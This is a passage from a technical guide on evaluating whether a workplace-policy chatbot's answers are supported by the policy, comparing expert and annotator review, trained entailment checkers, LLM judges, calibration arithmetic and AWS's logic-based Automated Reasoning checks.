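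Some of the added claims should be true in practice but missing from the policy, such as the one about the death certificate. Two HR officers who both know what the payroll office asks for may both approve such a claim, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal the mistake. Adding claims whose correct verdict is already known is the only way to detect an error that all the experts share.

### Trained annotators compared with experts

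Experts' time is expensive, so it is useful to know how much of the work other people can do. Rashkin and colleagues tested their "according to" definition with nine full-time annotators, who were trained for the task but had no background in linguistics. The annotators judged several models' output on four datasets: two of answers in conversations, one of news summaries and one of sentences describing tables. Five annotators judged each item, and the majority verdict counted.

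Annotators judged each output in two stages. They first read the output and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decided whether they could understand all the information in the output. If they could, they were shown the source and decided whether it fully supported that information. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source at first was crucial to keeping annotators strict. People are used to making sense of what others tell them, so they tend to forgive unclear text, especially when they can use the source to fill in what is missing.

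Training began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items, in which the annotators explained every rating in writing. The researchers used the explanations to identify common mistakes and revise the instructions. The annotators later collected cases they found difficult. The researchers decided how to rate these cases and added the recurring types to the guidelines.

Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the source supported the output 88 to 92 percent of the time, with alpha between 0.69 and 0.79. Agreement on whether the output was understandable varied more, with alpha ranging from 0.46 for news summaries to 0.91 for one of the conversation datasets. Agreement may be lower for policy documents, because annotators could flag and skip an item if its source was hard to understand without expert knowledge, as policy documents often are.

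Two of the researchers acted as experts and judged 50 items from each of two datasets. They worked separately at first, then discussed their verdicts until they agreed, and marked some items as acceptable either way. The annotators agreed with these experts less often than with one another:

| Question and dataset | Annotators with one another | Annotators with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Supported? Conversations | 89% (alpha 0.76) | 78% (alpha 0.54) |
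| Supported? News summaries | 89% (alpha 0.69) | 86% (alpha 0.61) |
| Understandable? Conversations | 96% (alpha 0.91) | 81% (alpha 0.54) |
| Understandable? News summaries | 80% (alpha 0.46) | 60% (alpha −0.04) |

An alpha of about zero means that the annotators and experts agreed no more often than expected by chance on whether a news summary was understandable. Most disagreements involved vague wording, and the experts tended to be stricter. For example, only the annotators accepted a summary that claims anyone can improve their "tasting skills" in four hours but doesn't say what they would be tasting.

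The stricter verdict was sometimes the worse one. In the conversations, most disagreements about support arose because the answer and the source named someone differently. For example, one answer stated that John Mayer had created a charitable fund, and the source attributed the fund to "mayer". The experts marked the answer as unsupported because "mayer" might have been someone else. But the same passage mentions that the fund auctions "exclusive john mayer items", so "mayer" is almost certainly him.

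These experts knew the test well but were not specialists in the subjects of the articles and conversations. The comparison therefore shows the effect of slow, careful reading and discussion more than that of subject knowledge. It suggests that a trained non-specialist can do much of the checking when a policy is written in plain language, but it does not show how such a person would compare with an HR officer on a term like "partner".

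Rashkin and colleagues also tried other versions of the task on 200 news summaries, using untrained annotators. One left out the question of whether the summary was understandable, one replaced yes or no with a five-point scale, and one had annotators judge each sentence separately. No version matched the experts significantly better or worse than the original. Only 50 summaries had expert verdicts, however, so the test could have missed small differences. All the versions ranked the models in the same order.

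A single yes-or-no verdict on each answer may therefore be enough to choose between two models. It was also the quickest method, averaging 204 seconds per summary against 258 for judging each sentence. But an employer that wants to correct its chatbot's answers needs to know which claims are unsupported, so judging each sentence is usually worth the extra time.

### Expert studies of policy documents

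Specialists' verdicts may not be usable. Juhasz and colleagues had 16 experts from UN bodies, other international organisations and national governments judge answers about climate laws and policies over three weeks. The experts had a written guide, and at least two judged each answer. They produced 2,361 sets of labels for 1,138 answers.

The experts' labels on whether answers were faithful to the retrieved passages were too noisy to serve as an answer key, so the researchers instead compared automatic checkers with one another and reviewed samples by hand. They did use the experts' labels to identify answers that broke the tool's rules, such as those on impartiality.

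Having only about two labels per answer may have caused part of the difficulty. If two experts disagree, there is no majority, so someone has to resolve the disagreement or discard the answer. The experts also had to judge several qualities of each answer, and a person who is also judging impartiality and formatting may pay less attention to whether every claim is supported. An organisation with limited expert time would probably do better to ask fewer questions about each answer and set aside time to resolve disagreements.

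Writing good test claims takes expert effort too. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a set of claims about published policy research. They used AI to draft claims but had difficulty getting complex, high-quality ones from it, and they had to refine or correct its output substantially. An employer that adds unsupported claims to a sample should therefore have an expert write or edit them. Unedited drafts from a model may be too easy to reject, which would make the experts look more reliable than they are.

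The RAND researchers sorted claims into six categories of truthfulness instead of two, to distinguish problems such as unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies and conflicting opinions. The AI systems they tested chose the right category only 48 to 54 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time, so the systems had some ability, but not enough to replace experts on fine distinctions. Abdurahaman and colleagues describe the tests as preliminary and recommend trying newer reasoning models, which may do better.

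Experts need to take particular care when a policy report describes the conflicting views of employers and unions without endorsing either. The answer "The report recommends longer leave" would then be unsupported, even if a passage quotes a union official who recommends it. An expert who knows the debate can usually tell whose view a passage expresses, but one with strong opinions about the debate may be less reliable.

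### How many answers to check

An organisation usually checks a sample of answers and uses the result to estimate how the chatbot performs in general. If the sample is random, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent confidence level is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share of answers that pass and *n* is the number checked. If 90 percent of 400 answers are grounded, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400), or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 87 and 93 percent. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 3,460 answers, because cutting it to about a third requires a sample about nine times as large.

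The sampling unit should be the answer, even if the experts judge individual claims. Claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, since one misreading of the policy can produce several errors. Checking 400 claims from 100 answers therefore provides less information than checking one claim from each of 400 answers, and a margin of error calculated as if the claims were independent would be too small.

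The formula also fails when the experts find no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose all 300 answers in a sample are grounded. If the true error rate were 1 percent, this would still happen about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300). The result therefore rules out error rates much above 1 percent, but not a rate near 1 percent, at which a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a year would give about 100 ungrounded answers.

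This calculation assumes that the experts catch every error. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 2 percent. Claims with known verdicts also show what share of errors the experts miss.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot requires larger samples than measuring one. If the old version scores 90 percent on 400 answers and the new version scores 92 percent on another 400, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Giving both versions the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise, because neither gets an easier set.

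A random sample may contain few of the questions that matter most. Employees might ask about the 14-day limit every week but about a grandparent's death only a few times a year. The employer can check extra answers to the rarer questions and report those results separately. To calculate an overall rate, it should weight each type of question by how often employees ask it.

In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, annotators with some experience of the task took an average of 73 seconds to judge a conversational answer and 264 seconds to judge a news summary, which had a longer source. As a rough guide, one person working at the slower speed would need about 29 hours to judge 400 answers. Having two people judge each answer, and a third settle disagreements on a tenth of them, would take about 62 hours in total. Using five people for every answer, as the study did, would take nearly 150 hours.

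Annotators in every version of the task reported that reading the source took the longest. An employer can save time by grouping answers about the same policy, so that each expert reads the policy once before judging them. The expert should still look up the clause for each verdict, because it becomes easy to rely on memory after judging twenty answers about bereavement leave.

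## Checking support with language models

Experts cannot check every answer a busy chatbot gives, so many organisations use another model for some of the checking. One option is a small model trained only to decide whether a passage entails a claim. The other is an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether a document supports an answer.

### Trained entailment checkers

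Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) built *MiniCheck*, a small checker that later studies often use as a baseline. It takes a document and a claim, usually one sentence, and produces a score between 0 and 1. The claim counts as supported if the score is above a threshold, normally 0.5, and as unsupported otherwise. The output doesn't distinguish contradicted claims from those the document doesn't address, and it comes without an explanation.

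If there are several documents, MiniCheck scores the claim against each one and keeps the highest score, so one document has to support the whole claim. This is a problem when software has split a policy into chunks and a claim depends on more than one of them. For example, "With 12 months' service, you can take 1 day's paid leave when a grandparent dies" depends on both section 1 and section 7 of the leave policy, so the employer would have to join those sections and submit them as one document.

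Tang and colleagues wanted the checker to test every fact in a claim and to combine information from different sentences. Existing training data had few examples that required this, so they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to create some in two ways:

- **From a claim to a document.** GPT-3.5 split a human-written claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that established it only in combination, then wrote a document containing all the sentences. This document supported the claim. GPT-4 then wrote another version without one of the sentences, which usually left the claim unsupported.
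- **From a document to a claim.** GPT-4 summarised each third of a human-written document in one sentence. The researchers removed sentences from the text one at a time and used a model to check whether the rest still supported each fact in the summary. They also paired each summary with the other two thirds of the document.

In the leave example, the two sentences could be "Paid leave requires 12 months' service" and "She joined two years ago". Together they show that the employee has enough service. Removing either one leaves text that looks much the same but no longer supports the claim, so a checker cannot get these examples right by looking for similar words.

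The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. They tested the checkers on 13,000 claims that people had labelled, taken from ten datasets of material such as news summaries and answers to web searches. They scored each checker by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims it accepted and the share of unsupported claims it rejected. The best version of MiniCheck scored 74.7 percent and GPT-4 scored 75.3 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so neither was very accurate. Checking all the claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

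Few of these claims required evidence from distant parts of a document, although policy exceptions often do. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found that a larger version of MiniCheck did much worse than the best language models on claims that took several steps of reasoning. They trained their own checker, ClearCheck, on invented claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. On the hardest set of claims, this training raised its F1 score from 58.5 to 66.0, still below the 75.1 of OpenAI's o1.

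*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent checker that also explains its verdicts. Its training rewarded explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right verdict. FaithLens averaged an F1 score of 86.4 across 12 datasets, compared with 80.7 for MiniCheck and 86.1 for GPT-5.2. Checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

At those prices, an employer whose chatbot gives 10,000 answers a year, each with four claims, would pay about $3 for FaithLens or $510 for GPT-5.2. A long policy would raise both figures, because the checker reads the policy again for each claim. Still, accuracy probably matters more than price for most employers. The small checkers make more sense for a service that handles millions of answers.

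### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives written instructions, the document and the answer. It can read a whole policy at once, split the answer into claims itself and give whatever verdicts the instructions define, along with its reasons.

In *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024) compared language-model judges with trained checkers on legal research. They started with GPT-4 answers that legal professionals had verified against the retrieved material, then had GPT-4o subtly alter them to create ungrounded versions. For example, one answer was changed so that a party's duty to preserve evidence ended when the party filed a motion to dismiss, rather than when it no longer expected litigation.

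On 316 test answers, ready-made entailment models scored between 0.51 and 0.60 F1, and a model trained on the legal data reached 0.62. GPT-4o scored 0.76 with a single prompt and took about 2 seconds per answer. The best method scored 0.77 but took 26 seconds. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract claims from both the answer and the sources, then compared the two lists. The entailment models mostly compared single sentences, which put them at a disadvantage when a rule and its exception were in different sentences. Trautmann and colleagues did not test MiniCheck.

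A judge's verdict also depends on how much of the source it sees. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and quote the exact words that supported each claim. The judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotes. Claude Opus 5 gave at least one exact quote for 98.0 percent of its claims, but the judge rated only 37.1 percent as fully supported by the quotes. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the figure rose to 85.1 percent. Most of the rejected claims therefore had support in the guidelines that the model had not quoted. An employer who wants to know whether the policy supports an answer should give the judge the whole policy.

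### A judge prompt in detail

Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026) print a full groundedness prompt in *VAKRA*, a benchmark for AI agents that answer questions using databases and documents. Their judge is GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It follows these steps:

1. List the substantial claims in the response, leaving out greetings and the like, and rewrite each one to stand alone.
2. Decide whether each claim is grounded, partially grounded or ungrounded.
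3. Combine the results. One ungrounded claim makes the whole response ungrounded. If there are none, one partially grounded claim makes it partially grounded.
4. Write a label, followed by the shortest possible explanation.

Applied to the leave policy, the four labels would work roughly as follows:

| Label | When the judge uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Every claim rephrases the document or follows from it by trivial common sense. | "With 12 months' service, you can take 1 day's paid leave when your grandmother dies." |
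| Partial | Some claim also needs common sense that is not trivial, and no claim is ungrounded. | "The 1 day for a grandparent won't be enough to attend a funeral on another continent." |
| No | At least one claim has no such basis. | "Your manager must approve the leave." |
| Unsure | An ambiguity leads to different verdicts on different readings. | "You can take 5 days when your stepmother dies." |

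The prompt has a separate rule for claims that the document lacks some information. These count as grounded only if the information is missing. "The policy doesn't say whether you need a death certificate" passes, but "The policy doesn't cover grandparents" fails because section 7 covers them. This rule prevents a chatbot from getting a good score by declining questions it could have answered. However, if a search missed section 7 and gave the judge only sections 1 to 4, the false claim about grandparents would pass.

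Another rule in the prompt is unsuitable for policies. Under it, a claim that rephrases part of the document counts as grounded "even if it contradicts other parts of the document". That may be reasonable in VAKRA, where the "document" consists of results from several tools. But a judge following this rule could pass the earlier reply about leave after a father's death, which left out the 12 months' service required by section 1. For a policy, the judge should be told to mark a claim as supported only if no condition, definition or exception elsewhere in the document changes it.

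An employer adapting the prompt should make some other changes:

- Include the question. The prompt has places only for the document and the response, so the judge would not know how long the employee has worked there.
- Replace "no" with "contradicted" and "not addressed".
- Allow common sense for interpreting a rule but not for adding one. Otherwise the judge might label the claim about the death certificate as partial.
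- Require the deciding clause before the label. A model that writes its label first may simply defend it in the explanation.

### How often judges agree with people

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o with human judges. A US government institute runs TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems. In the RAG track, 45 systems wrote answers with citations on 36 topics. The judges read nearly 11,000 answer sentences, each paired with the first passage it cited, and rated the support as full, partial or none.

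On 22 topics, people judged the pairs from scratch, and their verdicts matched GPT-4o's 56 percent of the time. On the other 14 topics, people saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and they agreed with it 72 percent of the time. The topics differed, but some of the increase probably came from people deferring to the model. An employer should therefore collect its experts' verdicts before showing them the judge model's.

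GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges. Of the 6,742 pairs that people judged from scratch, they found no support in 2,338, while GPT-4o found none in 1,211. It sometimes rated a sentence as partially supported because the passage was on the same theme, or overlooked an unsupported detail at the end of a sentence. It also confused similar terms, such as "police" and "security specialists". Even so, GPT-4o's scores ranked the 45 systems in much the same order as the human scores did, so a judge can be good enough to choose between two chatbots even if it is unreliable on a single answer.

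The human judges made errors too. Some missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Another person rejudged a sample of 537 disagreements from scratch. On the topics that people had originally judged from scratch, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the original human judge 31 percent of the time. Thakur and colleagues suggest that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. The result shows that one hurried human verdict is a poor standard, but GPT-4o also disagreed with the new judge in about half of these cases.

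Agreement was higher in a test on statutes. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers, and agreed with human raters 88.3 percent of the time. It rejected 15 percent of the answers that the raters considered correct and approved 3 percent of those they considered incorrect. The judge tended to fail answers that were right but not specific enough. The test measured correctness rather than support, and comparing an answer with an official answer is probably easier than comparing it with a whole policy.

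Judging legal reasoning seems harder. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had language models assess whether extracts from European human rights cases were enough to justify the outcome. Llama and Mixtral models reached only fair agreement with a legal expert (kappa of 0.2 to 0.4). The test covered 30 documents, too few for a reliable estimate.

### Wrong labels in checker tests

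Studies usually score checkers against human labels, so errors in the labels can make a good checker look bad. Seo and colleagues looked for such errors in 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. They ran four language models on every example and picked out those where at least one model disagreed with the label. Three LLM judges then reviewed the models' reasoning, which left 344 examples where it seemed sound. Pairs of researchers inspected these by hand and found:

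- 117 examples with the wrong label, or 6.7 percent of the full set
- 159 ambiguous examples, or 9.1 percent
- 68 examples where the model was wrong

After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine checkers, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Small differences between checkers on older tests are therefore weak evidence that one checker is better than another.

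The method could not find a wrong label if all four models agreed with it, so some errors probably remain. The percentages also don't apply to the original datasets, because the researchers had already filtered out many examples, including claims too vague to verify.

The ambiguous cases resemble the problems experts face with policies. In 38 percent of them, the document gave incomplete or indirect information, and in 30 percent the wording could be read in more than one way. Another 20 percent depended on knowledge that a reader might not have, and 10 percent on how precise a number had to be. For example, readers might disagree about whether to accept "1,000" when the document has "1,000.3". The experts' written criteria can settle some of these points in advance.

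### Known failures

A language model judge can identify a missing exception without treating it as decisive. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that reached the right result but did not cite the good-faith exception that decided the case. Three language models gave it 5.5 to 6 points, and GPT-5.4 Pro's comments mentioned the missing section. The human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. A support check should not allow partial credit as exam grading does. If an exception changes what the employee is due, the judge's instructions should require it to fail any answer that ignores the exception.

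A judge may overlook a subtle contradiction if it reads a long document all at once, but it may miss evidence elsewhere if it reads only a chunk at a time. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) proposes doing both. The judge first compares each claim with overlapping chunks, then checks it against the full text, using the earlier results as a guide. For the leave policy, the second pass would give the judge a chance to find section 7 after section 2 had appeared to settle the question.

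Numbers and dates are difficult to check when the claim requires a calculation or a table. The hardest set in the tests by Seo and colleagues included financial tables and other structured data, and MiniCheck scored only 59.3 on it. The judge also has to check that a policy answer applies the number to the right event. It is safer to have the judge extract the event, the date and the time limit, and have ordinary software calculate the deadline.

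A judge may also approve a claim that is true but unsupported. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) tested whether models check a statement against both a patient's X-ray report and a cited reference article. For example, "cardiomegaly is absent" might agree with a report of a normal-sized heart but cite a sentence that does not support it. Five general-purpose language models accepted 83 percent of such statements on average, mostly because they checked the report and ignored the citation. Models the researchers had trained on examples of this error accepted 17 percent. If a policy judge's prompt included both the policy and an informal HR guide, the judge could similarly approve a claim about death certificates that only the guide supports.

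The opposite error occurs when a document contradicts what the judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in an answer key with false ones and asked 13 models to mark answers strictly against the altered key. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, no better than guessing. The largest drop came from rejecting answers that matched the altered key. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem, and larger models were not consistently better.

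This is less of a concern for policies. Those false answers were random names or terms of the same type, and GPT-4o scored higher, at 77.1 percent, when the false answers were plausible. GPT-5 scored 95.3 percent even with the random ones. An unusual leave rule is more like a plausible answer than a random one, so recent models may handle it well. The employer can check this by including its least typical rules in the test.

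Judges may also favour answers from their own model family, perhaps because related models misread a clause in the same way. FACTS Grounding uses judges from more than one company to limit this bias, but models from different companies can also share tendencies. When Thakur and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.1 rejudge cases where GPT-4o and people disagreed, it mostly sided with GPT-4o. The two models reached similar verdicts, but this does not show that either favoured its own answers. To test for favouritism, an employer can have experts label answers from several models and compare how often the judge wrongly approves each model's claims.

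### Calibrating a judge on expert labels

Calibrating a judge means measuring its errors against expert verdicts, then adjusting it to make the more harmful errors less common. The employer needs two sets of claims that experts have labelled, one for adjusting the judge and another for measuring the result. Using one set for both would make the judge look better than it is.

Both sets should include many unsupported claims of every important type: missed exceptions, wrong dates, claims that are true but not in the policy, and false claims that the policy doesn't address something. Leaving out a type can hide a serious weakness. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained some checkers on data with no statements that contradicted the patient's report. These checkers passed the standard tests but accepted 83 percent of AI-written statements that the report contradicted, compared with 24 percent for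 checkers whose training included contradictions.

Suppose the second set has 200 claims, and the judge's verdicts compare with the experts' as follows:

| | Experts: supported | Experts: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: supported | 108 | 16 |
| Judge: not supported | 12 | 64 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 172 claims, or 86 percent, but its error rates are more useful:

false approval rate = 16 ÷ (16 + 64) = 20%

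false rejection rate = 12 ÷ (108 + 12) = 10%

In normal use, far fewer claims will be unsupported. If 50 of every 1,000 are, the judge will catch 40 of them and approve 10. It will also reject 95 of the 950 supported claims, so only 40 of the 135 claims it rejects, or about 30 percent, will be unsupported. About 1.2 percent of the claims it approves will be unsupported.

The share of claims the judge rejects, 13.5 percent, is therefore a poor estimate of the chatbot's error rate. The employer can correct it with the measured error rates:

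true rate = (share rejected − false rejection rate) ÷ (1 − false approval rate − false rejection rate)

The correction gives (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.10), or 5 percent, but it is sensitive to small errors. If the false rejection rate were 8 percent instead of 10, it would give 7.6 percent. With only 120 supported claims in the set, the margin of error on that rate is about 5 percentage points, so the employer would need many more labels for a precise estimate.

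The employer can raise a trained checker's threshold to reduce false approvals, but this also increases false rejections. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues set each checker's threshold so that it accepted 90 percent of supported examples, then compared how many unsupported statements each one accepted. A policy team might instead fix the highest false approval rate it can tolerate, then measure how many good answers the checker rejects. Adjusting the threshold doesn't always work well, because most trained checkers give scores near 0 or 1, as Tang and colleagues point out, so small changes have little effect.

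The employer can adjust an LLM judge by clarifying its instructions or adding worked examples. Seo and colleagues found that including nine examples in the prompt improved nearly every model they tested and raised o1's F1 score from 85.4 to 88.7. Borderline claims that the experts have settled make good examples, as long as they come from the set used to adjust the judge. The employer should measure the error rates again whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt, or makes a major change to the policy.

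### When a person should decide

A person should review a claim when:

- the judge answers "unsure", or a trained checker's score is close to the threshold
- two checkers disagree
- the verdict depends on an undefined term, someone's discretion or a conflict between policies
- a wrong answer could do serious harm, such as a dose taken from a hospital protocol

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can make the same mistake. A claim about a dose should still be reviewed even if both models agree on it.

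If the employer wants to avoid discarding good answers, experts also need to review the rejected claims, which are 135 of every 1,000 in the example above. The difficult examples that Seo and colleagues inspected took about four minutes each. At that speed, the review would take nine hours. The employer should also send experts a random sample of approved claims, because reviewing only rejected claims would never reveal a false approval.

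## Translating the policy into logic

An LLM judge can read every rule in a policy correctly and still apply the rules wrongly. Another way to check an answer is to translate both the policy and the answer into formal logic, then use conventional software to work out whether the answer follows from the policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a tool for this called Automated Reasoning checks. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), most of them at AWS, describe and test the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

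### How Automated Reasoning checks work

The first three steps happen once for each policy, and the other three for each answer:

1. A language model goes through the policy in pieces and writes variables and rules for each piece. Every variable has a type, such as a number, and a description in English.
2. Software merges variables that mean the same thing and combines the pieces into a policy model.
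3. Experts can correct the policy model. The tool shows them the rules as "if … then …" sentences, and they can describe a correction in English or write test questions with the verdicts they expect.
4. Several language models (three in the published tests) separately translate the question and answer into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion, which is what the answer claims.
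5. Software compares the translations. By default, the tool gives a verdict on a claim only if all the translations agree.
6. A solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true together, compares the claim with the policy model.

For the leave policy, the variables might be `serviceMonths`, `relative` and `maxPaidDays`, the most paid leave an employee can take by asking in time. Sections 1 and 7 together would give this rule:

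`(=> (and (>= serviceMonths 12) (= relative GRANDPARENT)) (= maxPaidDays 1))`

The rule is written in SMT-LIB, which puts each operator before the things it applies to and uses `=>` for "if … then". It means that if the employee has at least 12 months' service and the relative is a grandparent, the maximum is 1 day.

The solver's step is mathematically reliable, but the translation can be wrong. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns that if the description of a variable like `serviceMonths` doesn't state the unit, a model may translate "2 years" as 2 instead of 24. The employee with two years of service would then appear to have only two months, and the tool would reject the correct answer of 1 day.

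### The four main verdicts

Let *M* be the policy model, *P* the premises and *C* the conclusion. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

| Verdict | Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ *C* | The conclusion must be true. | "With two years' service, you can take at most 1 day's paid leave for your grandmother." |
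| Invalid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ ¬*C* | The conclusion must be false. | "With two years' service, you can take up to 5 days' paid leave for your grandmother." |
| Satisfiable | *M* ∧ *P* ⊭ *C* and *M* ∧ *P* ⊭ ¬*C* | The conclusion could be true or false. | "You can take up to 5 days' paid leave for your brother", when nobody has mentioned length of service |
| Impossible | *M* ⊨ ¬*P* | The premises contradict the policy model. | A question that begins "I have six months' service and 5 days' paid leave" |

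The tool has to rule out "impossible" first. Contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so the claim would otherwise count as both valid and invalid.

"Valid" means the policy supports the claim, and "invalid" means the policy contradicts it. If the claim is "satisfiable", the solver also gives one case where it is true and one where it is false. In the example about the brother, these could be an employee with 24 months' service and one with six, which shows that the answer needs to mention the 12-month condition.

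The policy model has no variable for certificates, so the tool reports that it could not translate the claim about the death certificate and gives none of these verdicts. It has separate results for text that is too complex and for inconsistent translations.

A "valid" verdict covers only what the tool translated. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which the tool might find valid if no variable records whether the note is fake. It could also find "You can take 1 day's paid leave, and you'll need a death certificate" valid after translating only the first half. The overall result is the worst of the individual verdicts, but AWS leaves untranslated text out of that ranking, so an employer has to look for it separately.

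### The park example

Bayless and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented policy on park admission:

- Admission costs $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40 percent discount. Anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the admission fee with credits. Each credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and they come in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25 percent.
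- A 10 percent tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and a chatbot replies, "No, $35.40 is not enough." The visitor can in fact afford it by buying 15 credits:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Admission after discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
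| Cash paid towards admission | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | $0 | $9.00 |
| Tax | $3.25 | $3.21 |
| Total | $35.75 | $35.34 |

Bayless and colleagues gave the same question and answer to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both judged the answer valid. The models dismissed the credits because of the smaller discount, without calculating what the visitor would pay.

The tool returned "satisfiable", giving 0 credits as a case where the visitor can't get in and 15 credits as a case where they can. This verdict is too lenient, because the visitor asked whether there was a way to get in, and there is, so the answer is wrong. But the tool's version of SMT-LIB cannot express "there is some number of credits that would work", so the tool treats the number of credits as a missing fact. It can therefore return "satisfiable" for a claim that a human checker would mark as contradicted.

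The verdict also depends on how the translation interprets "final expense". The translation taxes the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If it taxed the full fee of $38.125 instead, the total would be $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. The solver's proof holds only for the interpretation in the policy model.

### Results on government guidance

The main test used 522 question-and-answer pairs adapted from ConditionalQA, the UK government pages described earlier. Of these, 349 were valid. The researchers made most of the other 173 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing a "yes". Models translated the pages into rules, which nobody corrected.

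| Checker | "Soundness" | False approval rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 99.2% | 2.5% | 92.6% | 15.6% |
| The same, with a single translation | 98.6% | 4.2% | 93.8% | 31.7% |
| Three LLM judges, all agreeing | 98.3% | 5.0% | 92.1% | 29.0% |
| Three LLM judges given the extracted rules, not the page | 98.9% | 3.5% | 93.5% | 24.7% |
| One LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 94.8% | 15.6% | 87.4% | 53.5% |
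| *MiniCheck* | 90.4% | 28.9% | 82.9% | 69.3% |

Precision here is the share of approved answers that were valid, and recall is the share of valid answers that the checker approved. Bayless and colleagues emphasise soundness, which they define as:

soundness = 1 − (false approvals ÷ all cases)

A checker that approves nothing would score 100 percent. The counts add up to 1,566 judgements, three for each pair. Automated Reasoning checks approved only 176 of these, although 1,047 were of valid answers. Thirteen of the 176 approvals (7.4 percent) were wrong, so an employer cannot take the 99.2 percent to mean that 99 in 100 approved answers can be trusted.

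The three judges' approvals were about as reliable as those from Automated Reasoning checks, and the judges approved nearly twice as many valid answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them unsupported. At the measured rates, Automated Reasoning checks would approve about 148 valid answers and 1 unsupported one, while the judges would approve about 276 valid answers and 2 or 3 unsupported ones. In both cases, just under 1 percent of the approved answers would be unsupported.

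Requiring the translations to agree slightly lowered the precision of the tool's approvals. It cut false approvals from 22 to 13, but also cut correct approvals from 332 to 163.

The judges that read the extracted rules instead of the page had better precision and recall than the full tool, but they made 18 false approvals to the tool's 13. Much of the benefit may therefore come from writing the policy out as explicit rules, which an employer can do without a solver. Judges given both the rules and the page did worse, with 37 false approvals.

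These comparisons may not hold for current systems. Sonnet 3.7 is several generations old, and newer models could improve both the judges and the translations. The judges' prompt also contained long passages about confidence thresholds and test settings, which a judge does not need. Some of ConditionalQA's reference answers are wrong, which affects every row of the table.

### Correcting the policy model by hand

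A company's rules are usually longer and less tidy than these government pages. Bayless and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy into logic twice, once automatically and once with a person correcting the result. They tested both versions on 62 items, some taken word for word from the policy and others written by a language model or by three people.

| | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
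|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 11 of 44 (25.0%) | 2 of 18 |
| With correction | 20 of 44 (45.5%) | 0 of 18 |

The paper gives the uncorrected version's false approval rate as 8.7 percent, but 2 of 18 is 11.1 percent. Correction clearly helped, but only about a third of the items were held out, so the person correcting the rules could have adjusted them to suit the others. The corrected version approved none of the 18 wrong answers, but with so few, its long-run false approval rate could still be about 15 percent. It also failed to approve 24 of the 44 correct answers.

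The corrections took several hours and raised questions that only the airline could answer. For example, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but the policy doesn't make clear whether this includes those who travelled anyway.

Exceptions caused a recurring problem. The policy begins with a general rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. It later allows refunds in special cases, such as when the airline denied the passenger boarding. The translation turned these into two separate rules, so a question about a passenger denied boarding returned "impossible".

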